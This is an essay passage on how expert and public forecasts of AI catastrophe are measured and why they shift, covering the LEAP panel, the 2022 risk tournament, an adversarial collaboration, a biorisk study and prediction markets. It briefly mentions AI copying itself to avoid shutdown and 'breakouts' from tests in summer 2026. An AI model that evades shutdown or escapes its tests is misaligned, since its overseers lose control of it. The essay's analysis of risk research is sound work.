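The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, began in June 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to survey the panel every month for at least three years and to start repeating earlier questions in the second year. By the end of the third wave, 339 experts had completed at least one survey: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their record of accurate short-range forecasts, and about 1,400 members of the public.

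The institute pays experts about $167 for each completed survey, plus prizes for accurate forecasts and well-argued reasons. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey, compared with about 16 minutes for the whole ESPAI questionnaire. Only about 280 (7%) of the roughly 4,000 experts on the institute's recruitment lists completed at least one survey. Other participants joined by routes such as a recommendation from a fellow expert.

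The people who joined differ from those the institute invited. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 14% of invitees. Only 8% of respondents worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of invitees. Weighting the answers to correct for these differences did not meaningfully change the main results. That is reassuring for the first three waves, which covered topics such as electricity use and working hours, but less so for questions about catastrophe, where ties to effective altruism probably matter more.

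The panel first repeated a question in its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Members placed AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity; level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. The table shows the average expected level among people who answered both times.

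| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A group of 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely level rose from 38% to 53%. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If these percentages apply to the 264, about 40 people made a large move up and 29 made a large move down, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. So the evidence for a real shift comes mainly from many small moves in the same direction. A survey of different people each time, with samples of this size, could easily have missed the shift.

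None of this shows that the danger line moved. An expert may raise her estimate of AI's impact, even to the level of agriculture's, because she expects more cures, more danger or both. In the same wave, 57.5% of the experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, did ask about danger. Members estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. They answered once on the assumption that AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant to human workers, and once on the assumption that it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave these answers:

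| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The ratio is highest for 2030, when the two scenarios differ most clearly in what AI can do. Even a slow start leaves 70 years for AI to become dangerous before 2100.

The same members also estimated the chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI if progress is rapid and about 30% if it is slow. This share could help track change, because people who are pessimistic about one danger tend to be pessimistic about others. If a war or a pandemic made members more pessimistic about everything, their estimates of AI risk would rise, but AI's share of the total might not.

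For smaller disasters, the usual order of the groups reverses. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70%, experts at 62% and the public at 35%. Superforecasters therefore think serious harm from AI is likely, and their answers in other studies show that their doubts are about extinction.

The panel has asked the catastrophe question only once, so there is a baseline but no trend. The tenth wave, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and appears to be the latest published, covered the benefits of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Forecast life expectancy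 in the United States in 2100 is 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid.

Together, the two waves may suggest one reason people who agree about the risk tolerate different amounts of it. Moving from the slow to the rapid scenario adds eight percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that would kill at least 800 million people, which amounts to at least 64 million expected deaths. At 1.15 million lives saved a year from the three diseases, offsetting those deaths would take about 56 years. This arithmetic is crude and combines medians from different surveys. Someone might accept the gamble after counting the other medical gains, but a person who cares about the generations lost in a collapse would refuse it. Members were not asked in either wave how much risk they would accept.

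### Drawing a line through two forecasts

Two points on a risk curve and a tolerance are enough to sketch a danger line. What follows is an illustration, because the tolerance is invented. Place the slow scenario at 0 and the rapid scenario at 1, and assume that risk grows by the same factor with each equal step between them. For a tolerance t, the position of the line is

x = ln(t / R_slow) / ln(R_rapid / R_slow)

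The median expert puts the risk by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. With a tolerance of 5%, x is ln(2.5) divided by ln(5), or 0.57, so the line lies 57% of the way from the slow to the rapid scenario. The next table shows how the line moves if the estimate or the tolerance changes. Its last column assumes instead that risk grows by the same number of percentage points with each step.

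| Case | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Tolerance | Position, equal factors | Position, equal points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 10% | 5% | 57% | 38% |
| Rapid progress seems safer | 2% | 6% | 5% | 83% | 75% |
| Tolerance rises | 2% | 10% | 8% | 86% | 75% |

Either change produces nearly the same upward drift, so a repeat of the ninth wave would need a question about tolerance to tell them apart. Switching the assumption about the curve's shape also moves the starting point by 19 percentage points, roughly 70% of the drift in either case. Analysts would therefore have to keep to one assumption or find a third point on the curve. A risk estimate for the "moderate" scenario, already described in LEAP's first wave, would supply that point and show whether the curve bends.

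For many people, the line would fall outside the range between the two scenarios. Someone who tolerates a 1% risk would reject even the slow scenario, and someone who tolerates 20% would accept the rapid one. The position also can't serve as a rule for engineers, because nobody can examine an AI system and see that it is 57% of the way from one scenario to the other.

Another difficulty is that the scenarios describe both the pace of progress up to 2030 and the abilities AI has by then. Members of the panel said that fast progress is itself dangerous, so part of the gap between 2% and 10% may come from the pace. A world that reached the same abilities in 2045, with 15 more years to prepare, might be much safer. Separately, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* disputes what was measured by an early question asking members how likely each scenario is.

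### The 2022 tournament

Before LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers. Participants wrote out their reasons, read one another's, and could earn money by persuading others.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a lesser catastrophe, the figures were 20% and 9%. The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and even with money on offer.

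If four months of paid argument barely moves people, a large change in a group's average over a few months probably has another cause, such as new members, a new question or a striking event. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The commenter suspects that experts who commit to months of debate about the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas, which would help explain their higher estimates. Nobody has tested this, but the loss of half the experts makes the final gap between the groups hard to interpret.

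By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters underestimated it more, and that the error appeared on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

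LEAP's members have made the same mistake. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. In the eighth wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours before that survey closed.

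These errors concern dates and don't affect the risk curve, but anyone who was calm in 2022 because powerful AI seemed far off now has less reason to be. The accuracy results can't show who is right about extinction, because the experts and superforecasters scored about equally on the short-range questions but disagreed about the long-range ones.

### An argument between twenty-two people

In April and May 2023 the institute tried a more intensive method, described in its *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*: an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI risk, whom the project found through staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the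 project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to arguments from the project. The drop from 25% to 20% may partly reflect regression to the mean, since the project chose the concerned group for its high estimates.

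The two sides hardly disagreed about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. If an existential catastrophe requires AI at that level, dividing each group's estimate of the risk by its estimate of the chance of reaching that level gives a rough point on its risk curve, which is 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned. At a tolerance of 1%, such AI would be far above the danger line for the concerned group and well below it for the sceptics.

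The sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly even after such AI exists. Their median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The groups were much closer on the chance of a very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction or a severe loss of well-being or population. The sceptics put it at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. To a large extent, then, the sceptics think the worst dangers will come later and take forms other than extinction.

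The project's most useful product for tracking opinion is a list of *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change participants' estimates the most. One of the strongest was whether an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as METR, would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments that this would happen but said a demonstration would shift their views. The concerned participants would worry less if years of further progress produced no such finding.

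Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute calculates that one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of participants. This figure averages over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the participants thought each one. A finding that could change minds a great deal therefore scores low if both sides consider it unlikely. The questions that would move the two groups also mostly differed. The concerned group cared about progress in alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend), while the sceptics cared about lethal technologies and visible attempts by AI to gain power. AI's near-term effect on the economy would move neither group much.

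A list like this lets an observer compare how people said they would react with how they do react. The breakouts of summer 2026 resemble the demonstrations the sceptics asked for, although breaking out of a test differs from copying oneself and resisting shutdown. Asking the 22 participants again now would show whether the sceptics have changed their views as much as they predicted.

Both groups also named their peers' views as a crux, saying they would update strongly if others like them did. That is reasonable, since a well-informed colleague's change of mind is evidence, but it can make opinion shift suddenly. When a few people change their minds and others follow them, counting every change equally overstates the new information. In a panel that publishes its results to its members, such as LEAP, this could turn a small shift into a large one.

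### When a test is passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's July 2025 study, summarised in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, comes closer than any other in this section to measuring a risk curve for abilities that anyone can check. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change in 13 scenarios, each supposing that AI had gained a particular ability by early 2026.

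The median expert initially put the annual risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which poses practical problems from laboratory work with viruses. Someone who agreed with both estimates and would accept a 1% annual risk would therefore place the danger line below that level of ability.

Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but it had done so by April 2025. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it performed as well as the top team. AI had probably also met another of the conditions, strong performance on long written questions about making biological threats.

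The experts' estimates show that they were surprised when AI passed the test. An expert's overall estimate of 0.3% should be an average of her estimates for the cases where AI passes and where it doesn't, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is. Her estimate if AI passes is 1.5%, so if p is the chance she gives to its passing, p × 1.5% can be at most 0.3%, and p can be at most 20%. Now that AI has passed, to be consistent she must either raise her estimate for 2028 to around 1.5% or explain why she no longer believes that figure.

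When she gave the 1.5%, she may have imagined that AI would pass the virology test by becoming superb at everything. o3 passed without such broad improvement, so she could reasonably decide that the test had measured less than she thought. But people can always find a reason to discount a test once a machine has passed it. If the institute asked the same 68 people the original questions again, their answers, and especially their reasons, would show how many had raised their estimates and how many had quietly redefined what counts as dangerous.

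The study also shows how much risk estimates depend on safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4%, removing nearly nine tenths of the added risk, with protections against tricking AI models into helping and a law requiring companies that make synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Researchers who found a lower estimate in a follow-up would have to ask which safeguards respondents now believe are in place.

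Epoch AI, a research organisation, provides a partial follow-up with a different group in its analysis of a survey in which 421 people forecast AI developments during 2025. Respondents were mostly junior, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts for AI's scores on several technical tests were close to the actual results. For example, they predicted 40% on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. But they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", and it did. One event can't prove a 30% forecast wrong, but the respondents' written reasons show that many doubted AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. Epoch AI judges that GPT-5.2 can give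 such help.

Respondents to the same survey forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. Those forecasts can't be scored, because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Forecasts tied to a company's own ratings are easy to check while the company keeps issuing the ratings, but it can stop whenever it rewrites its policy.

### Prediction markets and forecasting sites

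Forecasting sites record opinion continuously, so they can show how it moved in the week after an incident, which a yearly survey can't. On Metaculus, users post probabilities, revise them whenever they like and earn points for accuracy. On Manifold, they trade with play money, and the price of a bet serves as the crowd's probability. Kalshi and Polymarket work the same way but use real money.

These crowds do well on questions that are answered within a few years. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the platforms' forecasts implied, so roughly one in five of those given a 20% chance came true. But the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. The questions also ran from hours to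 years, so the good record is weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2100 will be.

Prediction markets give traders almost no incentive to price extinction risk accurately. Consider a market that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct by 2100. A trader who is sure of extinction can profit only by reselling at a higher price beforehand, because nobody would be alive to collect the dollar. A trader who is sure of survival can bet against extinction, but if the contract trades at 5 cents, she pays 95 cents now to receive $1 in about 75 years. That is a return of about 0.07% a year, less than almost any savings account pays. The price can therefore stay at 5 cents for decades, even if it is wrong, because traders have little reason to correct it.

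Points have the same defect. Under a common scoring rule, a forecaster who gives extinction a probability p receives ln(1 − p) if it doesn't happen. That score is highest when p is zero, and she will see it only if humanity survives. A user who cares only about points therefore does best to answer 0%, whatever she believes. Users who answer honestly have other motives, such as pride or a sense of duty, which may weaken or strengthen over time without any change in the danger.

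LEAP's prizes have a milder version of this problem, since even a survivor would have to wait until 2100 to win one for the catastrophe question. Conditional questions are also hard to score, because at most one of the slow and rapid scenarios will come true and forecasts for the other can never be checked. The 2022 tournament tried to avoid the long wait by paying people to predict what other participants would say. The people who did this best also gave lower estimates of extinction. Skill at predicting other people's answers may go with skill at judging risk, but this method rewards knowing the crowd's opinion, and a tracker that rewards agreement may miss the start of a shift in opinion.

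Thin trading is another weakness. Manifold copied a LEAP question about the share of American working hours that people will do with AI's help in 2030. The market page, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*, shows sums of about a thousand units of play money. Its central estimate is between 20% and 25%, not far from the 18% that LEAP's median expert gave. But one determined user could move the price in such a small market in an afternoon, and an observer might mistake that for a change in expert opinion.

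The crowd has also changed a great deal lately. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes prediction markets growing from an obscure hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry. Many of the new participants are machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition in August 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters at Metaculus. The bots trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 0.26 in the summer of 2026, a gap too small to distinguish from chance.

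A Metaculus line that runs from 2022 to 2026 may therefore start with the views of human hobbyists and end with the forecasts of a mix of people and bots. The mix may well improve the forecasts, but if the estimated risk falls, an observer can't tell whether people lowered their estimates or bots with lower estimates joined. The solution is to treat the site as a panel and follow only the accounts that forecast the same question at both dates. Even then, bots need more care, because the company behind an account can replace the underlying model overnight.

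Better AI forecasters don't yet solve the harder problem of drawing a risk curve. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says AI forecasters match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. He also complains that prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions and that people exploit the wording of the rules.

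Markets are more useful for questions about what governments will do, because traders can expect to be alive when the market pays out. Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A market on that question would provide a running estimate of where traders expect officials to draw the line, though its price would also move with forecasts of how soon AI will reach that line. Its usefulness would depend heavily on the rules for what counts as a restriction. LEAP didn't count the US government's suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, because the models were already on sale.

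## How wording, outcome and time horizon change the estimate

Two people with the same view of AI can give very different estimates because they answered different questions. The most extreme example comes from a survey that Ezra Karger and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023 with the results of the institute's tournament. They asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, about the same extinction risks that the experts and superforecasters assessed. Answering in percentages, the median graduate gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

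The team then gave the same people a different form, as Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *#200*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Respondents first saw about ten events with known odds, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

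| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, after the examples | Size of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

A drop of nearly six orders of magnitude is far larger than any change of opinion in the surveys and panels described so far. If one survey had used the first form and a later survey the second, concern about AI would have appeared to vanish.

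The new form changed both the examples and the format, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement suspected the format, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections, where the figures usually run from 5% to 95%. Another suspected the examples and suggested rerunning the experiment with the rare events as percentages and, separately, with everyday events as odds.

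Karger's team ran another version without the lowest odds on the list, and several people picked the lowest figure that remained. They seem to have read the list as a ranking and placed AI extinction at the bottom, so "1 in 30 million" may be no closer to their real belief than 2% was.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally find a risk less alarming as a percentage than as a frequency such as 1 in 20, so the format itself might affect estimates. Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" would then have to choose a smaller chance when writing odds. That could explain part of the drop, though hardly a factor of 600,000. The guide also recommends giving a figure in several formats. A survey could do this by showing a respondent who types 5% that this means 1 in 20, and letting her correct it.

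### What a written 5% means

ESPAI asks for percentages and gives no examples of rare events, so its 5% might be inflated in the same way. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace gives four reasons to doubt this. First, someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Second, many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which would be odd answers from people who meant minuscule numbers. Third, Karger's result is surprising, and researchers have observed it only once, as far as Grace knows. Fourth, people who have thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines give somewhat higher numbers than people who haven't, even though they have had more time to notice how rare most disasters are.

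Her first reason is convincing if people round. But they may instead pull every answer towards a middle value suggested by the question. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, finds this pattern in laboratory experiments, sports betting and official surveys of inflation expectations, even when respondents have an incentive to report what they believe. The percentage people write down for something rare therefore isn't always a literal report of their belief. For example, *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) insists that nobody thinks one person in five is transgender, although people cite a YouGov poll as proof that Americans do.

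A simple formula shows what such a pull could do to ESPAI. Suppose respondents start from a default of 50% and move only a fraction w of the way to their real belief, measured in log odds:

ln(written odds) = w × ln(believed odds)

With an invented w of 0.32, the answers come out like this.

| Believed chance | Written answer |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
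| 1 in 100 | 19% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% |

This also weakens Grace's second reason. A written 10% could stand for 0.1% while a written 50% still means 50%, with no strange jump between them. Her fourth reason is stronger, since reflection should make people rely less on the default. But it isn't decisive, because worried people also have more reason to think about the subject.

Nobody had tried the second form on experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview. An employee of his institute expected a smaller effect among them, because they are more used to probabilities and many of the experts already had a number in mind. A reader replied that even a thousandfold drop would transform the debate, and an effect smaller than 600,000-fold could still be that large. AI researchers' 5% is probably somewhat higher than what they believe, but it seems unlikely that most of them mean one in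 a million.

Asking about a risk can also create some of the worry. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a Forecasting Research Institute post, describes how people treat a very unlikely event as impossible until someone asks about it, and then give it too much weight. Researchers can at least find out which survey format works best by testing formats on questions with known answers. Karger's example is how likely a falling fridge is to kill someone. Early results from a project led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov, with a few hundred participants, suggested that some formats produce more accurate answers for rare events.

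Inflated answers do less harm to measurements of drift if the format stays the same, but a survey that compresses answers still understates changes in belief. In the table above, a respondent whose belief falls tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, lowers her written answer only from 5% to 2.5%.

Answer ranges cause a different problem. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used seven of them, starting with "Under 5%" and "5–20%", while ESPAI respondents type a number. More than half of ESPAI's respondents give extinction a chance of at least 5%, and fewer than half of those answering the general question give more than 20%, so the median researcher would fall in the 5–20% range on the Harvard form. An analyst who replaced each range with its midpoint would report that the median had risen from 5% to 12.5%, even though no one's beliefs had changed. The lowest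 range also groups someone who answers 4% with someone who answers one in a billion, so a survey using this form would miss a 600,000-fold drop that took place entirely below 5%.

### Which catastrophe

Newspapers tend to report all of the following outcomes as "catastrophe" or "doom".

| Outcome | Where it appears | Possible without any deaths? | Example that doesn't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 2022 tournament | No | AI takes power and a billion people live on |
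| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | ESPAI | Yes | A plague kills half of humanity, and the rest recover |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | 2022 tournament, LEAP | No | AI takes power peacefully |
| More than a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale intangible harm | MIT's Delphi study | Yes | An attack kills 100,000 people |
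| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP | Yes | A fraud costs $10 billion |

The broader definitions don't always include the narrower ones. A peaceful AI takeover is among the worst outcomes under ESPAI's definition but isn't a catastrophe under LEAP's, which requires a tenth of humanity to die. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of ESPAI's 5% is literal extinction. She suspects the fraction is low, since some respondents wrote in other fears. She also notes that the word "extinction" may bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does.

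The choice of outcome also changes how far apart two groups seem. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a probability of extinction from all causes six times as high as superforecasters did, but only about twice as high for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. For the smallest harms in the table, LEAP's superforecasters gave higher probabilities than the experts did.

The lower thresholds mix different kinds of loss. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the Delphi study described earlier, counts the collapse of democratic norms or of privacy as catastrophic. MIT Sloan describes the resulting risks as far above standard tolerability thresholds. But the nuclear industry's limits concern deaths. An expert who gives a 12% chance of catastrophe might be thinking almost entirely of money and privacy, so a comparison with those limits would require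 asking her about deaths separately.

ESPAI's extinction questions show how much a few words can change the estimate even when the outcome stays the same. In 2023, three versions went to random groups of respondents, and Grace and colleagues report these answers.

| Stated cause | Time limit | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
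| Future AI advances | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could end humanity, so the second probability can't logically exceed the first. Yet its median is twice as high and its mean is 3.2 points higher, a gap that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The 2022 wave had the same reversal, with a mean of 20.5% for the second question and 15.7% for the first. Naming a mechanism probably makes the disaster easier to picture. Switching a survey from the first wording to the second would therefore double the reported median.

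ESPAI's five-outcome question about HLMI produced a mean of 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes, lower than the answers to the question about extinction. If anything, it should have been higher, because "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction and the question assumes HLMI will exist. The number of answer boxes may explain the difference. Someone with no idea might start from 20% for each of five outcomes but from 50% for a single yes-or-no event, which is the kind of default Zihlmann has in mind.

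The two kinds of question also showed different trends in the same survey. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, but the mean for extinction from AI advances went from 15.7% to 16.2%. Sampling error could hide a fall of two or three points on the extinction question, but not one of five. This is another reason to be cautious about the apparent fall in researchers' worry.

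Dates depend on wording too. Some ESPAI respondents estimate when machines will outperform humans at every *task*, and others estimate when machines will be able to do every *occupation*. In 2023 the forecasts were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two events sound nearly the same. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ. The people asked about occupations had just considered truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs, which may have made full automation seem harder, and only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. After 2022, the forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the one for occupations moved 48 years earlier, so the size of the shift depended heavily on the wording, but the direction did not.

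### By when

An estimate without a deadline can't be compared with an estimate for 2100. The usual remedy is to assume that the risk is the same every year. If P is the chance of catastrophe over T years, the yearly risk is

r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

If the risk is the same every year, ESPAI's 5% chance over 100 years comes to about 0.05% a year. The AI safety leaders who gave a median of 25% in February 2026 were answering about the 74 years to 2100, which comes to about 0.39% a year, or 32% over a full century. Their 25% is five times ESPAI's 5%, but their annual risk is nearly eight times as high.

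This method works for asteroids, which are about as likely to strike in one year as in the next, but it works poorly for AI because the danger depends on what AI can do, which changes quickly. Much of the risk may come during a single transition, when machines first surpass people, after which the world is either ruined or fairly safe. The risks in different years also aren't independent. If nobody knows whether a safety method works, the first decade of relying on it will provide a lot of evidence about the second.

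Forecasters' answers don't fit a constant yearly risk either. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of AI-caused extinction at 0.02% by 2030, 1.1% by 2050 and 3% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.0001%, 0.03% and 0.38%. The table converts these into an average yearly risk for each period.

| Period | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2030 | 0.0025% | 0.00001% |
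| 2030–2050 | 0.054% | 0.0015% |
| 2050–2100 | 0.039% | 0.0070% |

The experts' estimate of yearly risk rises about twentyfold after 2030 and then eases, while the superforecasters' keeps rising. Converting the experts' 3% by 2100 to a 2030 figure at a constant rate would give 0.3%, about fifteen times their actual estimate.

The error can even go in opposite directions for two groups. In the adversarial collaboration, the final median estimates of an existential catastrophe by 2100 were 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned participants. At constant yearly rates, these would rise to about 1.6% and 94% over a thousand years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the groups gave 30% and 40% for that period. The concerned group must expect the danger to fall sharply if humanity gets through this century. The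 sceptics' figure is harder to interpret because the thousand-year question also covered a wider range of harms. The longer horizon and the broader outcome both pushed their answer up, and the published medians don't separate the two effects.

ESPAI better isolates the effect of the time horizon, since two of its extinction questions differ only in the time limit. Limiting the period to 100 years left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Either researchers expect most of the danger within a century, or many of them didn't pay much attention to the limit.

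Repeated surveys with a fixed deadline such as 2100 cover a shorter period in each wave. A safety leader who believes the risk is a steady 0.39% a year would answer 25% in 2026 and 22% in 2036 without changing her mind. If she had expected all the risk to fall in those ten years and nothing happened, her answer would drop to zero. A rolling deadline such as "within the next 100 years" keeps the length constant, but after a decade it includes ten new years at the far end, when AI may be far more capable. Asking about both 2050 and 2100 in every wave would let analysts compare the same calendar years.

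### A probability or a share of votes

A percentage in a survey answer may not be the probability of an outcome. In its first wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress. Members then predicted what share of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios.

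Readers objected that a scenario can be the closest match without coming true in every detail, and that a predicted share of votes isn't a chance of winning. A pollster who expects a candidate to take 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* explains the second problem in detail. The institute accepted the criticism and reworded its report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

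Three experts with different beliefs could all have answered 23%. One is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody will. A third gives rapid progress a 38% chance but thinks that only 60% of the panel would recognise it. The predicted vote share equals the expert's probability of rapid progress only in the second case, and even that expert might have answered 0% if she thought the question asked for the most likely result.

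LEAP's later wave on catastrophe gives risks that assume slow or rapid progress. Combining them into an overall risk would require the probability of each scenario, but the 23% for the rapid scenario is a forecast of a vote. The corrected wording could mislead someone tracking expert opinion over time, who might see "a 23% chance" in an early summary but not in the current report, and conclude that the experts had changed their forecast.

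According to the Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP's eighth wave asked members to estimate the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. This question has a clear, checkable answer, but members could raise their estimate either because they expect AI to improve faster or because they expect their colleagues to settle for a looser definition.

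### Personal estimates

Public figures often give a number without most of these details. Karger recalls an interviewer asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, for her probability that AI will cause human extinction. By his paraphrase, she said she had to be an optimist, then put it at perhaps 15%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a similar figure in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), but explained much more clearly what it meant.

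| Detail | Khan | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Human extinction | Existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment |
| Cause | AI | AI systems that seek power |
| Deadline | None mentioned | 2070 |
| Figure | About 15% | More than 10% |

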